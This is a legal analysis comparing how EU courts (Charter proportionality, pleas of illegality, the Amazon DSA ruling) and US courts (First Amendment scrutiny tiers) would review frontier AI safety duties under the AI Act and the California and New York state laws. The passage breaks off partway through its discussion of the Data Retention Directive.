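# Which Frontier AI Safety Laws Would Survive in Court: EU Proportionality Review and US Constitutional Review

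## What the laws require and how courts can strike them down

Frontier AI safety laws place duties on *frontier developers*, companies that train AI models above a legal threshold of computing power or capability. The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024. In the United States, the states have moved ahead of Congress, with SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. A frontier developer can challenge a duty in court by arguing that it violates a higher law. In the EU, that law is the Union's treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights. In the US, it is the federal Constitution, above all the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech.

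The same obligation can be fairly safe in one system and in real danger of being struck down in the other, because the courts start from different questions. European courts mostly ask whether a duty burdens a business more than its aim can justify, while American courts first ask whether it makes a company speak.

### The AI Act's rules for the most capable models

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) regulates many uses of AI, but only a few of its articles concern frontier developers. Those articles cover *general-purpose AI models*, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into other companies' products. The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built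 on a model.

Under the AI Act's *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps). The Commission can change this *compute threshold* by *delegated act*, a rule that supplements or amends non-essential parts of a law, as authorised by that law.

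The AI Act's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that the model will. The developer can contest the presumption with that notice by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission may reject the argument, and it may also designate a model that no developer has reported. After a designation, the developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and it must give new reasons.

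The duties come in two layers. The AI Act's *Article 53* obliges every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, to explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it, to have a copyright policy, and to publish a summary of the content used for training. (Article 54 adds that providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.) For models with systemic risk, the AI Act's *Article 55* goes further. Their providers must:

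- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, which means deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 55 leaves open how much testing is enough. A voluntary code fills much of that gap, and most of the large developers have signed it. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. A developer that does not sign the code must show by other adequate means that it complies with Article 55.

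The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* wrote in an accompanying statement that they had assumed the systemic-risk duties would bind only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the 10^25 FLOP threshold might soon fail to pick out the most advanced models, because some estimates put the number of models above it in the hundreds within a few years. A challenger could cite that warning, since a threshold that catches models well behind the frontier is harder to defend as necessary. The Commission could fairly reply that it has the power to raise the threshold.

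Developers have had to comply since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had power to enforce since 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says that its first tool is technical talks with developers and that it may use formal powers if talks are not sufficient. It can demand information and access to a model. Under the AI Act's *Article 93*, it can also request that a developer mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that fails to comply with such a request can be fined under *Article 101*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters.

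### Eight kinds of safety duty

The American state laws overlap with this list only in part. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) write in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and publicly disclose how they assess and mitigate risk, and that the RAISE Act imposes similar requirements. Some duties that matter for the comparison come from outside AI law. The General Court's judgment in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025) concerns duties that the Digital Services Act places on the largest online platforms, including an independent audit that the platform must pay for.

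Across all these laws, eight kinds of safety duty recur.

| Safety duty | Example | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Publish facts | A public summary of the content used to train a model | AI Act, Article 53 |
| Publish a safety framework or risk assessment | A developer's public account of how it assesses and mitigates risk | California's SB 53 |
| Report to an authority | Notice within two weeks that a model has crossed the compute threshold | AI Act, Article 52 |
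| Test and mitigate | Adversarial testing, and measures against the systemic risks it reveals | AI Act, Article 55 |
| Submit to audit | An independent audit at the company's own expense | Digital Services Act, Article 37 |
| Secure the model | Cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | AI Act, Article 55 |
| Protect whistleblowers | Protection for staff who report breaches of the AI Act | EU whistleblower directive, through Article 87 of the AI Act |
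| Obtain approval or obey an order to withdraw | The Commission's power to have a model recalled | AI Act, Article 93 |

Two of the examples need qualification. The AI Act does not require frontier developers in general to hire an outside auditor; its nearest equivalent is the Commission's power to demand access to a model and evaluate it. The leaders of the code's safety chapter thought existing EU whistleblower protections were too limited and recommended a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office.

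### How EU courts review a law

EU laws must respect the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (2012). The Charter right most useful to a regulated company is the *freedom to conduct a business* in Article 16, the right to run a business and use its resources freely, subject to law. A company can show an interference with this right quite easily, because the General Court requires only that a measure oblige it to take steps that may cost it a significant amount, that considerably affect how it organises its activities, or that require difficult and complex technical solutions. The testing and security duties in Article 55 of the AI Act would almost certainly qualify, so the argument in court will be about whether the interference is justified.

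Article 52(1) of the Charter (no relation to Article 52 of the AI Act) sets the conditions for limiting a right:

1. The law must provide for the limitation.
2. The limitation must respect the essence of the right.
3. It must genuinely meet an objective of general interest that the Union recognises, or a need to protect the rights and freedoms of others.
4. It must be necessary and proportionate.

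The essence condition differs from the rest. The article *Limits on Limitations* explains that a measure that compromises the essence of a right is automatically disproportionate, so a court does not weigh competing interests. A developer that must test its models and report incidents can still build and sell them, so this condition is unlikely to decide a case about such duties. A lasting ban on a company's only product would come closer to compromising the essence of a right.

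The outcome therefore depends mostly on *proportionality*, which has three steps. According to the case law formula in the European Parliament's *Competences of the Court of Justice of the European Union*, a measure must be appropriate for attaining a legitimate objective, it must go no further than the objective requires, and its disadvantages must not be manifestly disproportionate to that objective. For the duty to secure a model, a court first asks whether better cybersecurity makes theft or misuse of the model less likely. It then asks whether a lighter rule, such as requiring security only for the largest models, would protect the public equally well. Finally, it compares the cost to developers with the harm that the duty helps to prevent.

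In practice, the second step has lost much of its force, even though a good lawyer can nearly always think of a milder measure. The General Court follows a line of cases that give the legislature broad discretion wherever it makes political, economic and social choices and has to carry out complex assessments. In those areas, a measure is unlawful only if it is "manifestly inappropriate". The court said explicitly that showing the legislature could have chosen a less restrictive measure is not enough, by itself, to prove a breach of Article 16.

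Judges would probably allow the same latitude for frontier AI, because estimating the risks of a new technology is a complex assessment. But the discretion belongs to the legislature when it writes general rules, and it shrinks where a law seriously interferes with rights such as privacy. A fine on a single company also gets closer scrutiny, because Article 101 of the AI Act gives the Court of Justice unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so it may cancel, reduce or increase them.

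*Legal certainty* is a separate ground, which requires rules to be clear and their effects foreseeable to those they bind. EU courts accept general wording if a careful company, with legal advice where needed, can work out what it requires. The compute threshold is the AI Act's strongest point on this ground, because a developer can calculate its training compute. "State of the art" testing and "possible systemic risks" are much vaguer. The Commission promotes the code of practice partly by saying that signatories get more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. That helps the Commission's defence, but it also suggests that the Act's text alone could be clearer.

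### The routes into the EU courts

A national judge cannot strike down the AI Act. Only EU courts can review the legality of EU acts, according to course material from the Academy of European Law (ERA, 2022). A company can reach those courts by three routes.

The first is a *direct action* for annulment under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (2012). The grounds are lack of competence, breach of an essential procedural requirement, breach of the treaties or of any rule of law relating to their application, and misuse of powers. Proportionality and Charter rights fall under the third ground. A company starts in the General Court and can appeal to the Court of Justice only on points of law.

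This route has closed for the AI Act as adopted in 2024. Article 263 allows two months from publication. The rules of procedure of the General Court (2024) start that period at the end of the fourteenth day after publication in the EU's Official Journal and add ten days for distance. The Act appeared there on 12 July 2024, so the two months ran from 26 July to 26 September and the ten extra days ended on Sunday 6 October. The rules move a Sunday deadline to the next working day, which made Monday 7 October 2024 the last day to sue. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, appeared on 24 July 2026. By the same calculation, the deadline for challenging the amendments was 19 October 2026.

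Even if a frontier developer had sued in time, it would probably have lacked standing. *Status of Natural or Legal Persons* (Kucko 2017) finds that a private party challenging a legislative act must prove both direct and individual concern. *Direct Actions before the General Court* (Mertel 2023) explains that direct concern exists if the act changes the applicant's legal situation and takes effect automatically, with no intermediate rules, while individual concern requires that the act affect the applicant because of attributes or circumstances specific to it. A rule for every company whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP does not single out any particular company, however few it covers.

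Delegated acts are easier to challenge because they are not legislative acts. Article 263 lets a company challenge a "regulatory act" by showing only that the act is of direct concern to it, as long as the act entails no implementing measures. If the Commission changed the compute threshold by delegated act, companies would have a new two-month period to challenge that act. Developers and the Commission would then probably argue over whether classification under the new threshold needs a further decision.

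Developers can also challenge an EU law through national courts. Under Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a national court that needs to know whether an EU act is valid may ask the Court of Justice, and a court of last instance must ask. Garot notes in *Preliminary rulings on validity of European Union acts* that writers often present this remedy as a counterweight to the strict standing rules for direct actions. Frontier developers would find it hard to use in practice, because the Court of Justice refuses hypothetical questions and so requires a genuine national dispute that depends on the law's validity. The Commission, not the national authorities, enforces the duties on the most capable models, which leaves few obvious occasions for such a dispute.

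That makes the *plea of illegality* the most realistic route. Under Article 277 of the same treaty, a company challenging an EU decision addressed to it may argue that the general law behind the decision is invalid, even long after the deadline for challenging that law directly has passed. The General Court requires that the general rule be the legal basis of the decision or have a direct legal connection with it. A developer could raise the plea when challenging a designation, a fine, or a binding demand to withdraw a model, as Amazon did when challenging its designation under the Digital Services Act. The developer would still have to challenge the decision within two months of being notified of it, plus the ten-day extension for distance.

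### How US courts review a law

The US Constitution has no counterpart to the freedom to conduct a business. Ordinary economic regulation needs only a rational connection to a legitimate public purpose, and it nearly always survives. A company that wants stricter review of a disclosure law must rely on the First Amendment. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that the government regulates a company's speech when it compels the company to publish information about its products. Courts then choose among three tests.

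Courts apply *strict scrutiny* by default to laws that regulate speech based on its content, which usually include laws that dictate what a company must say. The government must show that the law is "narrowly tailored to serve compelling state interests", a test few laws pass.

*Intermediate scrutiny* applies to *commercial speech*, which is speech tied to a company's products or transactions. The Supreme Court set out the test in *Central Hudson* (1980), a case about a ban on advertising by an electricity company. If the speech concerns lawful activity and does not mislead, the government must show that:

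- its interest is substantial;
- the regulation directly advances that interest;
- the regulation is not more extensive than necessary to serve it.

Later decisions softened the last condition to require only a reasonable fit between the law and its purpose, not the least restrictive means.

*Zauderer review* is the most lenient test. It is named after a 1985 case in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no win, no fee" services to disclose that losing clients might still owe costs. A compelled disclosure in commercial speech survives if it is "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial government interest, and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome.

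The outcome often depends on which test the judge picks, and that choice has become hard to predict, partly because courts disagree about when *Zauderer* applies. Some apply it to compelled commercial disclosures in general, including health warnings and country-of-origin labels on meat. Others treat it as an exception to *Central Hudson* and apply that stricter test to other disclosures. A minority would confine *Zauderer* to correcting misleading advertising, in which case very few AI laws could rely on it.

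The word "uncontroversial" is harder still to apply. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required from crisis pregnancy centres, because they concerned abortion. One could read that case as covering only heated political disputes. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld a city's rule that retailers warn customers about carrying phones in a pocket, even though people disagreed about the danger of the radiation. Yet courts have since struck down required cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate, because the science was in dispute. AI law does not clearly fit either group of decisions. The size of a training dataset is a fact, but experts disagree about whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, and a state that makes a developer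 answer that question in public will have trouble calling the answer uncontroversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold therefore advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments.

Under strict and intermediate scrutiny in the US, the government bears the burden of proof, while in the EU the challenger has to show that the legislature was manifestly wrong. For a duty to publish a risk assessment, who bears the burden may matter more than the wording of any test.

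The *major questions doctrine* requires a federal agency to point to clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. Courts apply the doctrine when interpreting federal statutes, and it rests on the Constitution's grant of federal lawmaking power to Congress. They can use it to block a federal agency from regulating frontier AI under an old or general statute. The doctrine does not apply to SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, because elected state legislatures made those decisions themselves and need no permission from Congress to regulate business within their states. Congress can still override state law by statute. If a state agency interpreted its powers too broadly, the state's own law on delegation would apply.

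### What a winning challenger gets

American challengers usually want a fast result, which they can seek through a *preliminary injunction*, an order that blocks a law while the lawsuit continues. The challenger must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that an injunction is in the public interest. In First Amendment cases, the first condition tends to decide the rest, because courts treat even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable. If the court refuses the injunction, the law stays in force while the case continues, but the refusal doesn't establish that the law is valid.

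A court that finds one duty unconstitutional must decide whether the others survive. This is called *severability*, and state law governs it for state statutes. California courts ask whether the invalid part is grammatically and functionally separable, and whether the legislature would have enacted the remainder alone. A frontier law could lose its requirement to publish risk assessments and keep its incident reporting and whistleblower protections. EU courts can likewise annul part of an act if they can separate it without changing the substance of the rest.

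The two systems differ most in who benefits from a victory. Under Article 264 of the EU treaty, a court that upholds a direct action declares the act void for everyone in all 27 member states. Cruz Vilaça Advogados' *EU Law in Action* (2020) explains that the act is generally void from the date of its adoption, although the court may preserve some of its effects. A ruling of invalidity on a reference from a national court also has Union-wide consequences. A successful plea of illegality is formally narrower. The court annuls the decision against the one company and treats the general rule as inapplicable in that case. The Commission could hardly keep fining other developers under a rule the court had just found unlawful, but the rule would formally remain law until the legislature repealed it.

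In the US, a court order blocking a law often protects only the parties to the case. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably lack the power to issue injunctions that protect people who have not sued. If one developer wins an injunction against SB 53, California may keep enforcing the law against its competitors until they sue too or an appeals court sets a precedent. An injunction won by a trade association, however, normally covers its members. A Ninth Circuit precedent would bind federal courts in California but not those in New York or Illinois, which belong to other circuits, so the same duty could be blocked in one state and enforceable in another until the Supreme Court decides the question.

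European challengers wait longer for any relief. Bringing an action does not suspend the contested measure. The company must apply separately for interim measures and show both urgency and a plausible case. If that application fails, it must comply until the proceedings end. Amazon was designated in April 2023, and the General Court ruled on its challenge in November 2025.

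## Amazon's challenge to the EU's systemic-risk duties

The closest European precedent for Article 55 of the AI Act is Amazon's unsuccessful challenge to the *Digital Services Act* (DSA), a 2022 EU law that places extra duties on "very large" platforms, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about 10% of the population. In February 2023 Amazon published figures showing that its European store had passed that number, and two months later the Commission designated the store as a very large platform. Without disputing the count, Amazon argued that the law itself was invalid because it burdened marketplaces with duties that made sense only for social networks and search engines.

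Those duties resemble the AI Act's. A designated platform must assess and mitigate the systemic risks that arise from its design or use, if necessary by redesigning the service. It must pay for an independent audit, give vetted researchers access to data, offer users recommendations that do not rely on profiling, and keep a public, searchable repository of its advertisements. It must also set up a compliance department, publish transparency reports and pay the Commission a supervisory fee. These duties now apply directly to a frontier developer, because the Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026. Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* gives the end of December as the deadline for compliance.

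On 19 November 2025 the General Court dismissed Amazon's action in its entirety.

### When the court hears a plea of illegality

The deadline for challenging the DSA directly had passed, so Amazon challenged its designation as a very large platform and raised a plea of illegality. The Commission objected that Amazon was contesting the wrong provisions. The designation rested on Article 33 of the DSA, which determines which platforms count as very large, while the duties appear in Articles 34 to 43. The Commission argued that the articles containing the duties had no direct legal connection with the designation.

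The General Court found the plea admissible. It read Amazon's argument as a challenge to Article 33(1) insofar as that provision subjects marketplaces to the duties. The designation applied the criterion in Article 33(1), so it would have to be annulled if the criterion was unlawful. The court then examined the duties themselves, because Amazon argued that their burden made the criterion unlawful.

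Apple challenged a duty directly, but the court did not rule on whether the duty was lawful. In September 2023 the Commission designated Apple as a "gatekeeper" for its iPhone operating system under the *Digital Markets Act* (DMA), a law on fair competition in digital markets. Apple challenged the designation and argued that the interoperability obligations in Article 6(7) of the DMA violated the Charter. In *Apple v Commission*, decided on 8 July 2026, the General Court (2026) held this plea inadmissible because Article 6(7) was not the legal basis of the designation and played no part in its reasoning. The court accepted that Apple would have had no interoperability duty without the designation, but that did not mean the designation implemented the duty. Article 6(7) only defines what a gatekeeper must do once the Commission has designated it.

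Apple complained that it would have to wait for the Commission to accuse it of an infringement before it could challenge the law in court. The court answered that a gatekeeper may ask the Commission whether its planned measures are sufficient. If the Commission finds that they are not, it can adopt a decision specifying what the company must do, without finding any infringement. The company can then challenge that decision and raise its plea in the same case.

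The two cases differ only slightly. Under both laws, designation triggers the duties, and the court heard Amazon's plea largely because it attacked the rule that decides who is covered. MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026) reports that the Commission has appealed, arguing that the judges were wrong to allow the plea.

For now, a frontier developer would do best to copy Amazon and argue that Article 51 of the AI Act, which defines the models with systemic risk, is unlawful insofar as it subjects the developer to the duties in Article 55. It would also need a decision to challenge. The Commission designates each very large platform in a separate decision, but a developer that reports a model above the compute threshold and accepts the presumption of systemic risk may never receive one. A developer that wants to sue therefore has a reason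 to contest the presumption, because if the Commission rejects its arguments, it can challenge that rejection.

A company could probably challenge Article 55 itself only by contesting a decision that applies it, such as a fine. Apple's complaint would be stronger here because the AI Act has no close equivalent of the DMA procedure that lets a company ask for a ruling on its own compliance. A court might therefore interpret "direct legal connection" more broadly.

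A company cannot sue over unfavourable reasoning alone. Apple also contested the Commission's finding that iMessage was the kind of messaging service the DMA covers, although the Commission had decided not to designate it. The General Court refused to consider the point because the finding created no obligations. By the same logic, a developer that persuades the Commission not to classify its model cannot challenge the Commission's reasoning in court.

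### Why the duties were lawful

Amazon easily proved an interference with its freedom to conduct a business. The court inferred the burden from the list of duties and did not ask for proof of what Amazon had spent.

Amazon also conceded that the duties had a basis in law and left the essence of the freedom intact, since its store could still connect buyers with sellers. The court therefore had only proportionality left to review, and it applied the lenient "manifestly inappropriate" standard. It said the legislature has broad discretion over consumer protection, and noted that the wording of Article 16 allows public authorities to limit business activity in many ways. It added that protecting consumers can justify even substantial economic harm to some companies.

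Amazon mainly argued that marketplaces do not create systemic risk. Banks can cause each other to fail because they are interconnected, it said, but one marketplace's failure does not spread to others. The court replied that the DSA addresses risks to society as a whole, so it did not matter whether marketplaces formed a system among themselves. Amazon also argued that a threat to elections or children was far-fetched because the advertisements and reviews in its store are mostly about products. But its advertising terms prohibit political campaigning, deceptive content and pictures of children in dangerous situations, and the court treated those prohibitions as a sign that users might post such things. Amazon accepted that marketplaces could be used to sell illegal products, and it did not deny that its store contained some illegal content. The court therefore found that the legislature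 had made no manifest error.

The milder rules that Amazon proposed did not help it either. The court examined each of them, though its lenient standard did not require this, and found that it would work less well:

- Exempting marketplaces would leave their risks unaddressed.
- Qualitative criteria, or a presumption that platforms could rebut, would make designation slower and more expensive, which Amazon did not dispute.
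- Showing the advertising repository only to researchers and authorities would prevent consumers, journalists and consumer groups from checking how advertisers target people.

Amazon's argument about costs failed partly because its evidence was poor. It said that the repository would make its store less attractive to advertisers, but its economic study did not show this. The study also relied in part on another from 1953, and the court doubted that the older study applied to online platforms. Amazon objected to making complex changes to its IT systems but did not estimate their cost. A better-prepared challenger could avoid these mistakes, but the court also said that significant costs could be acceptable for companies with extensive resources.

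The court rejected Amazon's attack on the Commission's impact assessment. Even if the assessment was too optimistic about costs, the court said, the legislature does not always need one and is never bound by it. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no chapter on general-purpose models, so its impact assessment could not have estimated the cost of Article 55. After *Amazon*, that gap is unlikely to invalidate Article 55. The legislature still needs some factual basis, however. In *Spain v Council* (2006), the Court of Justice annulled a subsidy scheme for cotton because the Council could not show that it had taken certain labour costs into account.

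### Property, equal treatment, expression and confidentiality

Amazon's weakest claim was about property. The General Court held that administrative burdens do not interfere with the right to property, and the DSA did not take away Amazon's store. A court would almost certainly reach the same conclusion about testing and reporting duties for AI models.

The principle of equal treatment prohibits treating comparable situations differently, or different situations alike, without an objective reason. Where the legislature has broad discretion, a distinction is unlawful only if it is arbitrary or manifestly inappropriate. Amazon argued that small marketplaces sell more dangerous and counterfeit goods than large ones, so the law targets the wrong ones. The court rejected this argument because a store of Amazon's size might expose a great many people to illegal content in future, even if Amazon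 had policed it well so far. The court also considered ordinary online retailers different because they know what is on their own sites, whereas several million sellers use Amazon's.

The court accepted that requiring a marketplace to offer recommendations without profiling interferes with its freedom of expression, because the duty limits how it can present products. The court upheld the duty in a few paragraphs, reasoning that the legislature could balance commercial expression against consumer protection. In the US, the same interference could have shifted the burden of proof to the government.

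Amazon's most promising argument was about confidentiality. Article 7 of the Charter protects private life, which includes a company's confidential information, and the court applied a stricter test than under Article 16. It asked whether the disclosure was limited to what was "strictly necessary", meaning that no less intrusive measure would be equally effective, and whether the burden outweighed the objective. The public repository still met this test. Advertising accounted for only 7% of Amazon's revenue, anyone who saw the advertisements could already see much of the information, and the repository excluded data on how well an advertisement had performed, which Amazon considered the most sensitive. Researchers could get confidential data only after a reasoned request and had to show that they could keep it secure.

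A developer should therefore plead Article 7 alongside Article 16 whenever a duty makes it reveal secrets, because the court must then seriously consider less intrusive alternatives. Most of Article 55 would still pass comfortably. Developers send incident reports to authorities that must protect trade secrets, which is less intrusive than a public repository. The Commission's power to demand access to a model, including its source code, is harder to defend on this reasoning. The *Amazon* judges were reassured that the most valuable information stayed private, and for a frontier developer that information may be the model itself. The Commission would need to show that it could not evaluate the model equally well with more limited access.

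### Suspension and appeals

Amazon won temporary relief in September 2023, when the President of the General Court suspended the repository duty until the judgment but left the duty on recommendations in force. The Vice-President of the Court of Justice set the suspension aside in March 2024 because, as IEU Monitoring reported, the Commission had not had the chance to comment on some of Amazon's arguments. He then decided the application himself and refused it. He accepted that Amazon's case was serious and that publication would probably cause it irreparable harm. But he found that the public interest outweighed Amazon's because a suspension could delay the DSA's objectives for years and Amazon had not shown that its existence or long-term development was at stake.

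Amazon's failure to get urgent relief is a discouraging precedent for frontier developers. Amazon had to publish even though published secrets cannot be made secret again, and that is about as strong an argument for urgent relief as a company can have. A developer that objects only to the cost of testing would have a weaker claim, since it could in principle recover the money later. Pornographic platforms that asked for the same relief also failed (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

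The main judgment is not final, because both Amazon (Case C-40/26 P) and the Commission (Case C-47/26 P) have appealed to the Court of Justice. The retailer Zalando, which lost a similar challenge in September 2025, has also appealed. These appeals concern points of law, so Amazon cannot use its appeal to strengthen its evidence on costs. If the Commission wins its argument about the plea, the reasoning on proportionality will probably lose much of its value as precedent, and developers will have fewer ways to challenge the AI Act.

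In the meantime, the General Court has dismissed another action, brought by Technius, the company behind the adult video site Stripchat, on 14 October 2026. The subject headings in InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) show that this case also involved a plea of illegality against the DSA's designation rules, with legal certainty and equal treatment among the grounds. The court gave judgment even though the Commission had already withdrawn Stripchat's designation, so a company that drops below the threshold can still obtain a ruling.

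### Article 55 duty by duty

For each of the four duties in Article 55, the question is again whether it is manifestly inappropriate.

**Model evaluation** is the counterpart of the DSA's risk assessments and audits. A developer would have to argue that testing a model is a manifestly unsuitable way to find out what it can do, and that argument would almost certainly fail. The developer could propose voluntary testing as a milder rule, but then the companies with the most to lose from a bad result would decide whether to test. A better proposal would be to require testing only for a few named dangers, which would be cheaper and clearer. But this could miss an unlisted danger, and a court would probably prefer the broader duty for that reason.

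The vagueness of "state of the art" evaluation is a more serious problem. In *Amazon*, a German trade association complained that the DSA's duties were vague, and the court answered that the association had not shown how the vagueness stopped the duties from protecting consumers. That answer addressed suitability and left open whether a company could foresee what the duties required. Stripchat's argument about legal certainty concerned the designation rules, so it left that question open too. A developer could best raise the point after a fine for inadequate testing, when it could show that it had no way to know in advance which tests the Commission expected.

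**Risk mitigation** is the most intrusive of the four duties. It could force a developer to retrain a model, restrict its features or delay a release, and the lost revenue could far exceed the cost of testing. A similar duty in the DSA, under which a platform may have to change its design and terms of service, survived Amazon's challenge. Article 55 does not prescribe any particular measure, so a developer can hardly prove that the duty is disproportionate when a modest measure might satisfy it. The developer has a better chance if the Commission demands something specific and expensive, because the court would then review a decision about one company and one model, and the legislature's discretion over general rules would be less of an obstacle.

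Incident reporting looks the most likely duty to survive review. It costs little compared with running a frontier model, the information goes to authorities rather than the public, and there is no obvious milder way for the AI Office to learn of an accident in time to prevent the next one. Developers could dispute what counts as a "serious incident", but that is mainly a question of interpretation.

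The **cybersecurity** duty has no direct counterpart among the duties Amazon contested, so the precedent helps only by analogy. The case for the duty is still strong, because someone who steals a model can remove its safeguards and use it beyond the reach of the developer or the Commission. Developers also have a commercial interest in preventing theft, which makes it harder to argue that the duty is an unreasonable burden. The dispute would be about how much protection is "adequate", for instance whether it includes defences against foreign intelligence services. Such defences could be very expensive, and a company well behind the frontier could reasonably argue that its model does not warrant them.

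### Thin evidence and the compute threshold

Developers' best reply is that *Amazon* was an easy case on the facts, because people do buy dangerous toys and counterfeit medicines online. No AI model is known to have caused a catastrophe, and experts disagree about how likely one is. A court that defers to the legislature on observed harm need not defer as much on predicted harm, especially when the rules are expensive.

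This argument has some force, but less than it first appears to. The *Amazon* court asked whether large marketplaces "may" create systemic risks, and it put the burden on Amazon to show a manifest error. A developer would be asking the court to treat a good safety record as proof of future safety, which it refused to do in *Amazon*. EU courts also allow legislatures to act under scientific uncertainty, within limits. Severity matters to proportionality too, because a small chance of a very large loss of life can justify a burden that the same chance of a minor product defect could not.

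The Commission can defend Article 55 on more than catastrophic risk. The AI Act defines systemic risk to include actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security and fundamental rights. The code of practice focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, loss of control over a model, offensive cyber capabilities and harmful manipulation. The evidence is stronger for some of these risks than for others, but a court could uphold Article 55 based on the best-supported ones. In *Amazon*, the court found it enough that marketplaces could cause some of the harms listed in the DSA.

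Developers' own conduct would count against them, just as Amazon's advertising terms did. A company that has signed the code's safety chapter or published a framework for handling catastrophic risks will find it difficult to argue in court that those risks are imaginary. It could fairly reply that it was being cautious or that it signed under regulatory pressure, but this would fall well short of proving that the legislature made a manifest error.

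It is also somewhat circular to demand firm evidence of a risk before allowing a duty to look for that evidence. Amazon made a similar demand when it objected to giving researchers data to study risks that, it said, nobody had shown to exist. The court upheld that duty because it helps people detect and understand the risks. The same reasoning can support a duty to evaluate models. It supports expensive mitigation less easily, so thin evidence would hurt the Commission most there. If the Commission made a developer withhold a profitable model because of a danger that testing had not revealed, the developer would have a good case.

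The compute threshold raises a different problem because it fits its purpose less closely than the DSA's user threshold does. Each additional user is one more person whom illegal content can reach, whereas training compute is a rough guide to a model's capabilities, which are in turn a rough guide to the harm it could do. A developer can reach the same capability with less compute by using better algorithms, or reproduce much of a large model's ability by training a small model on the large one's outputs. The threshold will therefore miss some dangerous models and catch some fairly harmless ones.

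But the AI Act can correct both errors, because the Commission can designate models below the threshold and developers can contest the presumption above it. The DSA gives platforms above its threshold no comparable right. Amazon asked for one, and the court held that the legislature could refuse. It would be odd for the same court to accept the DSA's rigid threshold and find the AI Act's more flexible one manifestly inappropriate.

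If hundreds of models pass 10^25 FLOP, as the experts who wrote the code's safety chapter warned, the threshold will become a worse guide to which models are the most dangerous. This would give developers only limited help in challenging it, because in *Apple* the General Court repeated the settled rule that judges assess a measure on the facts and law at the time of its adoption. The threshold was adopted in 2024, when few models had reached it. The growing number of models is a better argument against a new Commission decision that relies on an outdated threshold, particularly as the Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary.

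A developer whose model is weak but took a lot of compute to train may not need to challenge the law's validity. The DMA also combines numerical thresholds with a presumption that companies can rebut, and Apple used this to keep iMessage out of the gatekeeper rules. The service met the thresholds, but the Commission decided not to designate it after a five-month investigation. Meta had to go to court. De Bandt's *Procedural rigor meets digital regulation* reports that in June 2026 the General Court annulled Meta's designation for Marketplace but upheld it for Facebook and Messenger. Neither company had to prove that the DMA was invalid to get these results. Similarly, an AI developer would have to produce evidence about one model, which it knows better than anyone, instead of showing that the EU was manifestly wrong about the risks of frontier AI.

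## EU laws the Court struck down for breaching rights

Companies rarely persuade EU judges that a legislature was manifestly wrong, but some challengers have won without having to prove that. When an EU law seriously intrudes on people's private lives, the Court of Justice reviews it strictly. The successful challengers relied on the rights to private life and to the protection of personal data, in Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter.

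### Telephone and internet records

The Data Retention Directive of 2006 required telephone and internet companies throughout the EU to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where. They had to keep them for six months to two years so that the police could use them to investigate serious crime. The directive did not cover what people said or wrote. A campaign group, Digital Rights Ireland, sued the Irish government over the rules, and in Austria more than 11,000 people brought constitutional complaints. Courts in both countries asked the Court of Justice whether the directive was valid.

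In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union declared the whole Data Retention Directive invalid. The Court deferred to the legislature less than usual. A legislature's discretion depends on the area, the right at issue, and the seriousness and purpose of the interference, and the Court considered this interference "particularly serious". Together, the retained records could reveal where people lived, how they moved around and whom they knew, and they covered practically the entire European population. People were also likely to feel that they were under constant surveillance, because they did not know when the authorities were using their data.

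Even so, the directive met most of the conditions in Article 52(1) of the Charter. It left the essence of the right to privacy intact because it did not give the authorities the content of communications. Fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, and the records helped investigators even though some criminals could communicate anonymously. The directive failed because the interference went beyond what was "strictly necessary". The court found four main defects:

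- The directive covered everyone, including people with no link to serious crime and people whose communications were subject to professional secrecy.
- It did not restrict access to particular serious offences or require a court or independent body to approve access beforehand.
- It set the same minimum storage period for every kind of data and gave no objective criteria for choosing a longer one.
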